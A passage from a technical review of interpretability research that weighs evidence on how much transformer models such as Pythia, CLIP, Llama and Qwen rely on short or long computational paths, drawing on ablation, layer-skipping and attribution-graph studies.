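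Chang and Bergen compared the subnetworks' *surprisals*, the negative log-probabilities of the tokens that actually come next, with those of a bigram model. The correlation exceeded 0.95 in every model and stopped improving once the subnetwork had roughly 10 million parameters, regardless of the full model's size. Much smaller subnetworks did nearly as well. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of 1.4 million parameters, or 0.17% of those the mask could include, reached 0.959. The full model's correlation was only 0.632, as expected of a model that uses more context than the previous token.

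The first MLP holds more of these parameters than any other block. Across Pythia 1B, 82.1% of the subnetwork is in MLPs and 17.9% is in attention layers, mostly in value and output matrices. A head that attends to the current token can help with bigrams because it transforms that token in place, as head 0.5 does in the docstring model.

The direct path does much worse. Chang and Bergen tested it by removing every parameter the mask could select, leaving the embedding, the final normalisation and the unembedding.

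| Parts kept | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| Direct path alone | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Direct path with a fitted linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |
| Best bigram subnetwork | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

Although the direct path has no access to context, it does not track bigrams better than the full model does in any of the three models. A structural reason for this in GPT-2 is that it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Apart from the effects of position and normalisation, its direct path therefore scores "Obama" after "Barack" the same as "Barack" after "Obama". Inserting a fitted linear map between the embedding and unembedding matrices raises the correlation above 0.9 in two of the models. The embeddings in those two models evidently contain most of the necessary information, but the unembedding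 can use it only after it has been transformed.

The first layer seems to do much of this. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's stream to the final stream and measured how far each map had to rotate the vectors. In GPT-2 large, the median rotation fell from 70.5 degrees before the first layer to 46.3 after it. The bigram subnetworks also rotated the vectors towards the final stream in the first layer, much more strongly than random subnetworks of the same size did.

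Finding a subnetwork doesn't prove that the full model makes bigram predictions internally, because choosing freely among millions of parameters is a powerful way to fit a target. When Chang and Bergen replaced everything except the embeddings and unembeddings with random numbers, they still found subnetworks with correlations of 0.965 to 0.986. They explicitly don't claim that the models make intermediate bigram predictions.

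Removing the subnetworks gives better evidence that these parameters matter. Without them, the models produced incoherent text that repeated one frequent token, while removing random parameters in the same proportions from each part of the model had almost no effect. But later layers also use the output of the first MLP, so the damage from removing these parameters isn't limited to bigram predictions. Chang and Bergen also trained masks to preserve the full model's predictions with very few parameters. In Pythia 1B, the resulting subnetwork shared 15.3 times as many parameters with the bigram subnetwork as expected by chance.

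Later layers can also get information about a token from the first MLP's output. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of an attention head in GPT-2 small, calls this output the token's "effective embedding" because the model uses it to identify the token after the first layer. In sentences with two names, this output was the key-side input that contributed most to the difference between the head's attention scores for the names.

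The effective embedding doesn't capture everything that later layers use. In the cases where the head was most useful, the head gave an average of 0.21 of its attention to the important earlier tokens. When the experimenters kept only the component of its key input along a token's effective embedding, that attention fell by a median of 0.09.

The direct path is useful in some models with an MLP. In a one-layer model trained on simple stories, *Weight-based Decomposition* found that the embeddings generally held the clearest bigrams and that the bilinear MLP mainly distinguished between bigrams according to context. The MLP also contributed some bigrams through terms in which the current token interacts with itself.

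The effect of truncation in models with MLPs therefore depends heavily on how one counts paths. If every block counts, keeping only paths of length zero discards most of the bigram prediction in GPT-2 and Pythia. If only attention heads count, a path from a token through any number of MLPs has order zero, because the information never leaves its position. The second convention keeps the original meaning of order as the number of times information moves between positions. But the order-zero part is then a deep non-linear network that acts on one token at a time, and one can no longer read it from a single product of two matrices.

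## CLIP image encoders: direct and second-order effects

Two sound measurements can seem to contradict each other when they count different paths. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) reports that in an image model with an MLP in every layer, the last four attention layers supply almost all of what components add directly to the output, while the MLPs add very little. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that removing one type of path from a single MLP layer of a similar model reduced the model's accuracy to 29.6%.

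Both results can be right, because much of what the late attention layers add to the output comes from earlier MLPs. Neither result shows how well the model would work without its longer paths.

### How CLIP classifies images

CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. Training on images with captions raises the cosine similarity between each image's vector and its caption's vector, and lowers it for mismatched pairs.

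This allows *zero-shot classification*, sorting images into categories without training on those categories. CLIP encodes a sentence such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for each category, and the image is assigned to the category whose sentence vector is most similar to the image's vector. Both studies tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

The image encoders in both studies are vision transformers. They cut an image into square patches, which serve as tokens, and map each patch's pixels linearly to a vector. They add one extra position, the *class token*. Every position can attend to every other because the encoder doesn't predict a next token. After the last layer, the model keeps only the class token's vector and multiplies it by a matrix $P$ to map it into the shared space.

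The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, so CLIP's direct path carries no information about the image. All image information in the output has passed through at least one attention head.

### Direct effects in the last four attention layers

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the final class token is a sum. Write $z^0_{\text{cls}}$ for its starting vector, and $\text{MSA}^l$ and $\text{MLP}^l$ for what the attention layer and the MLP in layer $l$ add to it. The image's vector is then

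$$P z^0_{\text{cls}} + \sum_l P\,\text{MSA}^l + \sum_l P\,\text{MLP}^l .$$

Each term is the *direct effect* of one block, and the attention terms split further into heads. The sum is exact despite the MLPs because it uses the blocks' outputs from a normal run. Gandelsman and colleagues handle the final normalisation by recording its mean and standard deviation in the same run.

The experiments used mean ablation to see which terms matter, replacing a term with its average over ImageNet's validation images. This changed the term only in the final sum, and later layers still received the block's real output, so it does far less damage than removing the block from the network.

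They tested three open versions of CLIP. In the model names, B, L and H stand for base, large and huge, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels.

| Model | Intact accuracy (%) | MLP direct effects averaged (%) | Class token's attention to itself also averaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.29 |

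Averaging the direct effects of all the MLPs together lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points. Also averaging the heads' contributions from the class token, as in the last column, made almost no further difference. The late heads therefore get nearly all their useful content from the patches.

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct effects of every attention layer up to some depth with their averages. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four layers, then fell drastically. In ViT-L-14, those layers have 64 of the model's 384 heads. In a further test, the researchers kept only these heads' direct effects, restricted each head to 60 directions that correspond to text descriptions, and replaced everything else with its average, and accuracy was still 72.77%.

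The pattern varies across vision transformers. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, averaged direct effects in six image encoders, working backwards from the last layer. CLIP and DINOv2, the two models not trained on ImageNet, lost all their accuracy once the last few layers were averaged. Accuracy in the four trained on ImageNet declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were averaged, which Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute to useful features being repeated across layers. In all six, the first few layers had little direct effect.

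### A direct effect is not an order-one term

A head's direct effect in CLIP passes through no later component, but the head's input has already passed through all the earlier ones. An order-one term passes through only one head, and that head reads the embedding directly. The ablations therefore don't support the conclusion that CLIP is a shallow model whose early layers hardly matter, or that truncation at order one would preserve most of its accuracy.

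In formulas, let $a_i$ be the attention that a head in layer $l'$ gives to position $i$ from the class token. Its direct effect is

$$P\sum_i a_i W_{OV}\Big(z_i^0 + \sum_{l<l'}\text{MSA}_i^{l} + \sum_{l<l'}\text{MLP}_i^{l}\Big),$$

where the brackets contain the whole residual stream at position $i$: the patch's embedding $z_i^0$ and everything that earlier layers added to it. (This leaves out the normalisation before the head, which one can treat as a recorded scale factor.) The order-one term is only the first part, $P\sum_i a_i W_{OV} z_i^0$.

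The difference already appears in a two-layer attention-only model. The second layer's direct effect is $H_2(x + H_1x)$, which includes the virtual heads, while its order-one terms add up to $H_2x$.

With more layers, the direct effect consists almost entirely of longer paths. In an attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a last-layer head's direct effect contains $13^{11}$ terms, about 1.8 trillion, only one of which has order one. The direct effects of the last four layers contain all but one in 28,561 of the model's terms, so averaging the direct effects of all earlier layers would leave nearly all the long paths in place. CLIP's MLPs prevent an exact count like this, but the same reasoning applies.

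Truncating CLIP at order one would probably destroy most of its accuracy. A patch's embedding is a linear function of its pixels, plus a vector for its position. With frozen attention patterns, each order-one term would be a linear function of a weighted average of patches. A sum of such terms seems unlikely to distinguish hundreds of kinds of animals and objects, although the attention weights would still carry some information about the image, since the full model computed them. Neither CLIP study tested this truncation.

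Balasubramanian and colleagues note that a direct contribution leaves out paths through later components. They also note that a "token" in their decomposition is a position in the component's input, not a piece of the original image. By the time a late head reads a patch position, the vector there may hold information from the whole image.

The distinction also matters for claims about where a model stores something. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) replaced the direct effects of four late heads in ViT-L-14 with their averages while the model classified people's occupations. A measure of gender bias fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose by 0.42%. Ablating random heads from the same layers did not have this effect, so these four pass information about gender to the output. But the ablation would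 give the same result if an earlier layer had computed the person's apparent gender.

### What neurons do through later heads

Part of a head's direct effect comes from earlier MLPs, and the 2024 study measured that part neuron by neuron. At each position $i$, a neuron in layer $l$ with activation $p_i$ adds $p_i w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector.

A neuron's direct effect is $P p_0 w$, where $p_0$ is its activation at the class token (position 0). This omits its activations at the 256 image patches in ViT-L-14. What the neuron writes at a patch can reach the output only if a later attention head moves it to the class token.

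The *second-order effect* counts the simplest of these routes, from the neuron through one later head to the output. For an image $I$, it is

$$\phi(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\,\sum_h \sum_i \big(p_i\, a_i^{l',h}\big)\big(P\, W_{OV}^{l',h}\, w\big),$$

where $a_i^{l',h}$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l'$ gives to position $i$ from the class token. The first bracket depends on the image, and the second depends only on the weights. In their experiments, Gandelsman and colleagues also included the recorded normalisation factors.

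Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 at one patch and zero everywhere else. Its direct effect is zero because it adds nothing to the class token. If a single later head attends to that patch with a weight of 0.2, the second-order effect is 0.6 times $P W_{OV} w$, which can be large.

Second-order effects are therefore part of the later heads' direct effects in the 2023 study, sorted by the neuron that produced the content, and not an addition to them. The MLPs can have negligible direct effects and still produce much of the content that the later heads write to the output.

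A second-order effect isn't a pure path of length two either, because the neuron's activation comes from the intact model and reflects everything the earlier layers computed. The formula expands the computation only from the neuron to the output, just as a direct effect covers only the step from the last component to the output.

### Accuracy lost by layer

Gandelsman and colleagues measured these effects in OpenAI's ViT-B-32, which has 12 layers. One layer at a time, they replaced every neuron's second-order effect with its average over about 5,000 training images.

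Layers 8, 9 and 10, counted from zero, caused the largest drops in accuracy. They come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects, layers 9 to 11 in this model. The MLP in layer 11 has no second-order effect because no attention layer follows it. In ViT-L-14, the largest drop was smaller and the losses were spread over more layers.

The model may still depend on its early layers, despite the weak results for them. An early neuron can also influence the output through later MLPs, through several heads in succession, or by changing where heads attend, and the formula excludes all of these routes. An early layer that acts mainly through later MLPs would have small direct and second-order effects, even if the model depended on it heavily.

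For layer 9, Gandelsman and colleagues compared two ablations.

| What they averaged in layer 9 | Accuracy (%) | Variance along one direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order effects only | 29.6 | 48.2 |
| The neurons' activations, so that later layers recompute | 52.3 | 11.0 |

The ablation in the second row removes the neurons' influence by every route, yet it does less damage than the second-order ablation, which removes only one type of route. Gandelsman and colleagues explain this by *self-repair*, in which later components make up for a missing one. Later layers can do this when they recompute their outputs from the altered stream. The second-order ablation prevents it by keeping the rest of the sum at its values from the intact run.

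Cancellation between routes could produce the same pattern. Suppose a layer raises the score of the correct category by 5 through later heads alone and lowers it by 3 through later MLPs. Removing the whole layer lowers the score by 2, but removing only the routes through later heads alone lowers it by 5. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each cause.

Truncation also removes some routes and leaves the others as they were in the intact model. A figure such as 29.6% measures how much the final sum depends on a group of routes, and it can overstate how much the working network depends on the neurons themselves. The experiment removes short routes and keeps longer ones, whereas truncation at a low order does the reverse.

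The last column of the table gives the share of a neuron's varying effect that lies along a single direction in the shared space. Although this share is below half for second-order effects, replacing each neuron's effect with its component along that direction hardly changed accuracy. Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for less than 2% of images, so a test of overall accuracy would probably miss the effect of a single neuron. Accuracy barely fell when Gandelsman and colleagues averaged the effects everywhere except on the 100 images where each neuron's effect was largest, but it fell a lot when they averaged them only on those images.

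As a separate check, they used these directions to find words that CLIP wrongly associates with a category, and then generated pictures containing the corresponding objects. The method worked best at making CLIP confuse dogs and deer. CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 of these pictures in 100, compared with 6.3 when they chose words using the neurons' total effects. For the other four pairs of categories, CLIP misclassified 5 to 8 pictures in 100 with the second-order method.

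*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) applied a similar analysis to versions of CLIP built on a convolutional network. These models apply a ReLU after every addition to the stream, so their output is not a sum over layers. But they end with a single attention layer, and the neurons just before it can reach the output only through its heads. The whole output can therefore be split into contributions from pairs of one neuron and one head. Bu and Gandelsman kept the 20% of pairs with the largest contributions and averaged the rest, which lowered ImageNet accuracy by only about 5% from 70.7%. Most paths were therefore dispensable, as with the pruned connections in the one-layer language model, but path length could not be used to identify them because all the pairs have the same length.

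### Evidence that early layers matter

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives an idea of what CLIP's early layers do by tracing how the model recognises a mobile phone in one image. A feature in layer 3 responds to the phone's uniform blue colour, one in layer 6 to the keypad, and one in layer 7 to devices with buttons. If a late head passes "phone" to the output, a list of direct effects would attribute the recognition entirely to that head.

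In a more quantitative test, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, replaced CLIP's MLPs with sparse approximations, which rebuild each MLP's output from features in the same layer and earlier ones. They did this at the class token, the patches or both, and let errors carry forward. The table gives the accuracy of ViT-B/32 on a 100-category version of ImageNet, where the intact model scores 80.42%.

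| MLP layers replaced | At the class token only (%) | At the patches only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 80.72 | 80.46 |
| 7–11 | 80.72 | 80.18 |
| 3–11 | 80.78 | 75.26 |
| 0–11 | 80.86 | 68.74 |

Errors at the class token were harmless, even with all 12 MLPs replaced. Errors at the patches became harmful once the replacement included early layers. This fits the two earlier studies, since the MLPs' outputs at the patches affect the model's output through later attention heads. It also shows that early MLPs matter even though their direct effects are small.

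These figures can't be used to rank the layers, however. Each row replaces more MLPs than the one above, so more errors accumulate, and the later approximations receive inputs that the earlier ones have already distorted. Accuracy also fell much less in ViT-B/16, where replacing all the MLPs at the patches lowered it from 84.34% to 81.40%.

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced contributions backwards from the output of another version of CLIP as it recognised icons for abstract concepts such as "angry". They gave the output a credit of one and divided it among the features that contributed positively, in proportion to their contributions. They then divided each feature's credit among its inputs in the same way. The total credit peaked in layers 0–1 and 4–5 and fell sharply after layer 6, which is almost the reverse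 of the pattern for direct effects.

This measure favours early layers by construction, because credit passes down through the layers and is counted again at each one. Suppose a 12-layer model has one feature per layer, and the output and every feature draw equally on the embedding and all earlier features. The first layer's feature gets credit of 1/2 and the last layer's gets 1/13, although both contribute equally to the output directly. The second peak, in layers 4–5, is harder to explain this way.

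Ding and colleagues also added noise to the features on the strongest paths. Fairly strong noise on features that held half of the credit raised the negative log-probability of the correct concept by more than 2 nats, far more than a matched random control did. These features clearly matter to the model's predictions, but the paths run through many layers, so we can't tell from this test how much of this increase came from the early layers.

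## Deep language models: how much later layers depend on earlier ones

Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads added little to a two-layer language model. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. The evidence about networks that deep comes from other measurements, such as skipping a layer to see which later layers change their output. These give some information about how layers build on each other, but none truncates the path expansion by order.

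### An illustration: from two layers to 80

The numbers here are an illustration, not data from a real model. Suppose the attention patterns are frozen and every layer adds a vector one tenth as long as its input. If the embedding has length 1, each term that passes through $k$ layers has length $0.1^k$, and a model with $L$ layers has $\binom{L}{k}$ such terms. (Each layer counts as one step here, so a term covers all of the layer's heads together.)

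If the terms all point the same way, their lengths add up, and the output has length $1.1^L$. If they point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up instead, and the output has squared length $1.01^L$.

| Order | 2 layers, aligned (share of length) | 80 layers, aligned (share of length) | 80 layers, unrelated (share of squared length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.6% | 0.05% | 45% |
| 1 | 16.5% | 0.4% | 36% |
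| 2 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 3 and above | none | 98% | 5% |
| Average order | 0.18 | 7.3 | 0.8 |

In a two-layer model, dropping the order-two term loses less than 1% of the total. With 80 of the same layers, dropping all terms above order two would lose 98% of the total if the terms are aligned, but only 5% of its squared length if they are unrelated.

If each layer adds $s$ times the length of its input, the average order is

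$$\frac{Ls}{1+s} \;\text{ for aligned terms, and }\; \frac{Ls^2}{1+s^2} \;\text{ for unrelated ones.}$$

The average order therefore depends on the strength $s$ as much as on depth. Raising $s$ to 0.3 gives an average order of 6.6 even for unrelated terms, and lowering it to 0.01 gives 0.8 even for aligned terms.

Terms can also cancel each other. If each of the 80 layers removes a tenth of whatever is in the stream, the orders alternate in sign. The order-seven terms total about −318, but the full sum is only 0.0002, so truncating at almost any low order would give a useless approximation.

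### Path lengths in image networks

Dong and colleagues' comparison with ensembles of shallow networks goes back to *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016). Veit and colleagues studied residual networks, image classifiers made of modules that each add their output to their input. Their main example had 54 modules and sorted small photographs into ten categories.

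A path can enter or skip each module, so there are $2^{54}$ paths. More than 95% of them pass through 19 to 35 modules. To find out which path lengths matter in training, Veit and colleagues measured gradients, the derivatives that training uses to adjust a network. They ran the network normally on a batch of images and then passed the gradient backwards through $k$ randomly chosen modules, using only the skip connections elsewhere. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially as $k$ increased.

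They multiplied the average gradient for each path length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

Multiplying by the number of paths is accurate only if their gradients point in the same direction. If they do, and each module on a path multiplies the gradient by 0.26, the average path length is about 11, which roughly fits the reported range. If the gradients instead point in unrelated directions, the same factor gives an average length of about 3. The estimate therefore overweights long paths, and short paths may account for even more of the gradient than it indicates.

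Veit and colleagues also trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active in each batch, so that the average path length was 11.5. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, and the difference was not statistically significant. Long paths were evidently unnecessary for training. The result doesn't show how removing long paths after normal training would affect a network's performance.

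Deleting modules from a trained network comes closer to that. Deleting any one module made no noticeable difference unless it was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting ten raised the error to around 20%. Deleting ten removes a larger share of long paths than of short ones, leaving 81% of the paths of length 1, 8% of those of length 11 and 0.04% of those of length 27. But since most paths of length 11 are also lost, the increase in error could come from losing paths of medium length rather than the longest ones.

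These networks have no attention heads, so path length in them counts modules and has no direct translation into order.

### Skipping a layer in Llama and Qwen

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested how layers depend on each other in the large language models Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (8, 14 and 32 billion). Most of their main results come from running the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems.

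They first ran the model normally and recorded the residual stream $h_l$ before every layer $l$. They then ran it again without layer $s$, which gave a different stream $\bar h_l$, and calculated how much each later layer's output had changed:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert} .$$

The value is 0 if layer $l$ writes exactly what it wrote before, and 1 if the change has the same length as the original output. Csordás and colleagues took the largest value over all positions and prompts, because a late layer might depend on an earlier one only occasionally. This makes low values stronger evidence of weak dependence, since a strong dependence at any position in any prompt would have produced a high value.

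Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers wrote much more than skipping one in the second half. But the late layers were about as important as the early ones for the current prediction. The late layers seem to make useful changes to the output mostly without building on each other.

A second version of the test skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measured changes after it. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later positions, apart from a few at the very top. This version is more informative about order, because a layer's output at one position can reach another position only if a head in a later layer attends to the first. The test can therefore detect V- and K-composition between positions, but not Q-composition, in which a head reads its query from its own position.

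The 8B, 405B and instruction-tuned 70B versions of Llama showed the same pattern. The contrast was weaker in Qwen 3. In its 32B version, early layers hardly seemed to use each other's output from previous positions. The model only began to gather information from those positions around layer 40, mostly in a single layer.

Even if late layers did not depend on one another at all, a model would not be limited to low orders. Suppose no layer in the second half of an 80-layer model used the output of another layer in that half. A path could still pass through all 40 layers of the first half and one of the second. If each whole layer counts as one step, only about one in 27 billion of the $2^{80}$ paths would remain, but those paths would pass through about 21 layers on average.

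Skipping a layer also changes the attention patterns of later heads, the inputs to later MLPs, and the length of the stream, which alters the normalisation. These changes pass through the layers in between before they reach layer $l$. A high value therefore shows that layer $l$ depends on layer $s$, but the dependence could be entirely through layer $l$'s attention patterns, which truncation by order would preserve.

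Csordás and colleagues removed one of these complications by subtracting a layer's contribution from the input to each later layer separately, without letting the change spread. Only a few pairs of layers then stood out in the test on later positions, and some were far apart. The researchers suggest these pairs could be multi-layer mechanisms such as induction heads. Induction would be a case of strong dependence between layers with a term of order one.

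### Strength and alignment in real layers

The same study provides rough measurements of the quantities in the illustration. In Llama 3.1 70B, the length of a layer's output relative to the stream was fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

The outputs changed direction at about the same depth. In the first half of the model, after the first few layers, they tended to have a negative cosine similarity with the stream, which suggests that these layers were partly erasing it. In the second half the similarity was positive, so the layers were strengthening what was already there.

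The two changes in the second half have opposite effects, since weak layers favour low orders and alignment favours high ones. The erasure in the first half is more worrying for truncation because it can make low-order totals overshoot. These are only hints, because the measurement compares a layer's whole output with the whole stream, whereas the illustration depends on the directions of individual terms. A layer that erases one thing and writes another can also have a similarity near zero.

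A deeper model doesn't necessarily rely on higher orders. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper 14B version, and the maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. They infer that the deeper model mostly spreads similar computation over more layers, though they tested only one pair of models.

In the illustration, this would mean more layers with a smaller $s$. Going from 40 layers with $s = 0.2$ to 80 layers with $s = 0.1$ raises the average order only from 6.7 to 7.3 if the terms are aligned, and lowers it from 1.5 to 0.8 if they are unrelated.

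Harder problems didn't seem to involve deeper computation either. Csordás and colleagues averaged the layer numbers, weighted by how much each layer affected later positions. This average did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. But the average measures where the influential layers are, so a computation that passed through ten early layers in sequence would lower it.

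### Model size and training method

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Layers in the second half again had much less influence on later layers and on later predictions.

They also looked for the depth at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. One measure was the layer where outputs switch from erasing the stream to strengthening it. The other two used the logit lens, which reads a prediction from an intermediate stream. One was the depth where the difference between this prediction and the final one fell below half its maximum, and the other was the depth where the two predictions began to share more than 30% of their top five tokens. The results below are for the instruction-trained models on school mathematics problems, as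 a share of total depth.

| Parameters | Layers | Outputs start strengthening the stream | Difference falls below half | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The share changes little with size on the first measure and rises slightly on the other two. Neither further training on long written reasoning nor harder tasks increased it. However, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are fragile. For one 1.5B reasoning model on the same problems, the share was 0.07 by the difference in predictions and 0.86 by the overlap in top tokens.

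A deep model need not depend weakly on its late layers. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters that started shallow and grew deeper during training. At each stage they inserted four new layers, copied from existing ones, in the middle of the model.

On a variable-tracking task, a conventionally trained 1.7B model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18. Models grown in two different ways kept improving until the last layer, and skipping their late layers did more damage. Loss on ordinary text was almost the same, at 1.96 and 1.97 nats for the grown models and 1.96 for the conventional model. On mathematical word problems, the grown models scored 18.59 and 16.07, compared with 13.75 for the conventional model.

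Two models can therefore predict text equally well on average and still depend on their late layers to different degrees, so truncation results from one family of models may not hold for another. Because Kapl and colleagues did not separate paths by order, it is unclear whether the grown models rely on longer chains or just do more independent work in their late layers.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports layer-skipping results similar to those for human-language models in protein sequence models with up to 15 billion parameters. The exception was ESM3, in which skipping layers in the first half also had fairly small effects.

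### Effective depth and what it leaves out

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use "effective depth" for a different quantity, which summarises how similar the stream is at different layers. They compared layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two layers arrange a set of texts in similar ways. If $c_{ij}$ is the score for layers $i$ and $j$, the effective depth is one divided by the average score over all pairs of layers, including each layer's score of 1 with itself:

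$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} c_{ij}} .$$

It equals $L$ if the streams at different layers are completely dissimilar, and 1 if they are identical up to rotation and overall scale. Gahtan and colleagues calculated it for sixteen language models with 6 to 64 layers, using 10,000 passages of web text. The values ranged from 1.08 to 2.30.

| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Value for uncorrelated updates |
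|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 24 | 1.08 | 1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 |

It would be easy to conclude that a 64-layer model with an effective depth of 1.34 makes real use of only one or two layers. Gahtan and colleagues explicitly warn against this. Layers add to a running total, so neighbouring totals are similar even when every layer contributes something new. If all the updates have the same size and are uncorrelated, the CKA score for layers $i$ and $j$ is $i/j$ when $i$ is the earlier one, and the effective depth is

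$$\frac{2L}{L+1} ,$$

which is below 2 at any depth. With two layers, for instance, the four scores are 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and the effective depth is 4/3, or 1.33. The last column of the table gives this value for each model.

Fifteen of the sixteen models fall below it, mostly because their layers' updates are correlated. Gemma 3 12B is above it only because of unusually large vectors at the start of each text, and it drops below when the calculation gives every token's vector the same length. Models with random weights have effective depths in the same low range, so the measure mainly reflects the additive structure of the network and gives little information about what the layers learned in training.

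A low effective depth doesn't indicate low order either. Suppose two networks receive a list of independent random signs, each +1 or −1, and every layer writes its result in its own direction. In the first network, layer $j$ copies the $j$th sign. In the second, layer $j$ multiplies the previous layer's result by the $j$th sign. The products are uncorrelated with each other, just as the signs are, so the two networks have the same effective depth if we leave out the initial embedding, as the formula for uncorrelated updates does. But no layer in the first network uses another layer's output, while the last layer of the second depends on all the earlier ones.

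The correlations that Gahtan and colleagues found also can't be used as a measure of alignment in the illustration. CKA is unaffected by rotations, so two layers can have a perfect score while writing in perpendicular directions.

### Path lengths in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured influence along paths of every length, so their method is closer to the path expansion. They studied an 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, they froze the attention patterns and normalisation factors, and replaced the MLPs with transcoder features and correction terms for what the features missed. They drew the result as an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the input tokens, active features, correction terms and candidate next tokens. An edge shows how much one node adds directly to another.

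To compare path lengths, they took the absolute value of every edge and rescaled the edges into each node to add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the entries of $A^k$ give the total strength of all paths with $k$ edges, and the influence over all lengths is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I .$$

Suppose a predicted token gets 60% of its input directly from the embeddings and 40% from a feature that depends only on the embeddings. The average path length is then $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$.

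Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths for one prompt, an analogy about capital cities. The average is 3.7 with transcoders whose features write only to their own layer, and 2.3 with *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features can also write directly to the outputs of later MLPs. The underlying model is the same in both cases, so the average depends partly on the method used to describe it.

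Neither figure is an average order, because a single edge can include several attention heads in succession. An edge combines every route between two nodes that passes only through attention heads and skip connections. An attention-only model would have no features, so each edge would run directly from an embedding to a predicted token, and the average path length would be exactly 1 even if nearly all of the output came from virtual heads.

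Two other features of the calculation affect the average. Because it uses absolute values, strong routes that cancel each other still count as influential, even though dropping them together would change nothing. The correction terms have no inputs, so influence that reaches one can't be traced back to the prompt. If they supply 20% of every node's input, a path with two edges keeps 64% of its strength and one with seven keeps 21%. Because longer paths lose more, the average is probably too low.

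The graphs provide some evidence that indirect paths matter. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the change in the model's predictions. Influence over paths of all lengths predicted these changes better than the direct edges to the output did, so an analyst who kept only the direct edges would more often misjudge which features matter. But the result is about paths through features, so it doesn't show whether the virtual heads within an edge are important.

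Freezing attention patterns also hides dependence between layers in attribution graphs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the model's answer to a feature active at the correct option. It didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, which apparently happened through attention. Kamath and colleagues later added their explanations of attention scores to such graphs to fill this kind of gap.

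Some long paths mainly preserve information that is already in the residual stream. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph with per-layer transcoders contained a length-seven path consisting entirely of features for Copenhagen. The graph with cross-layer transcoders replaced them with features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, so earlier information makes up a smaller share of the stream after normalisation, and later layers have to amplify whatever the model still needs.

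But the simpler graph can hide real dependence between layers. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen features activated a feature for Denmark, and they then reinforced each other. The cross-layer version doesn't show this interaction, so its short paths may partly be a product of the method.

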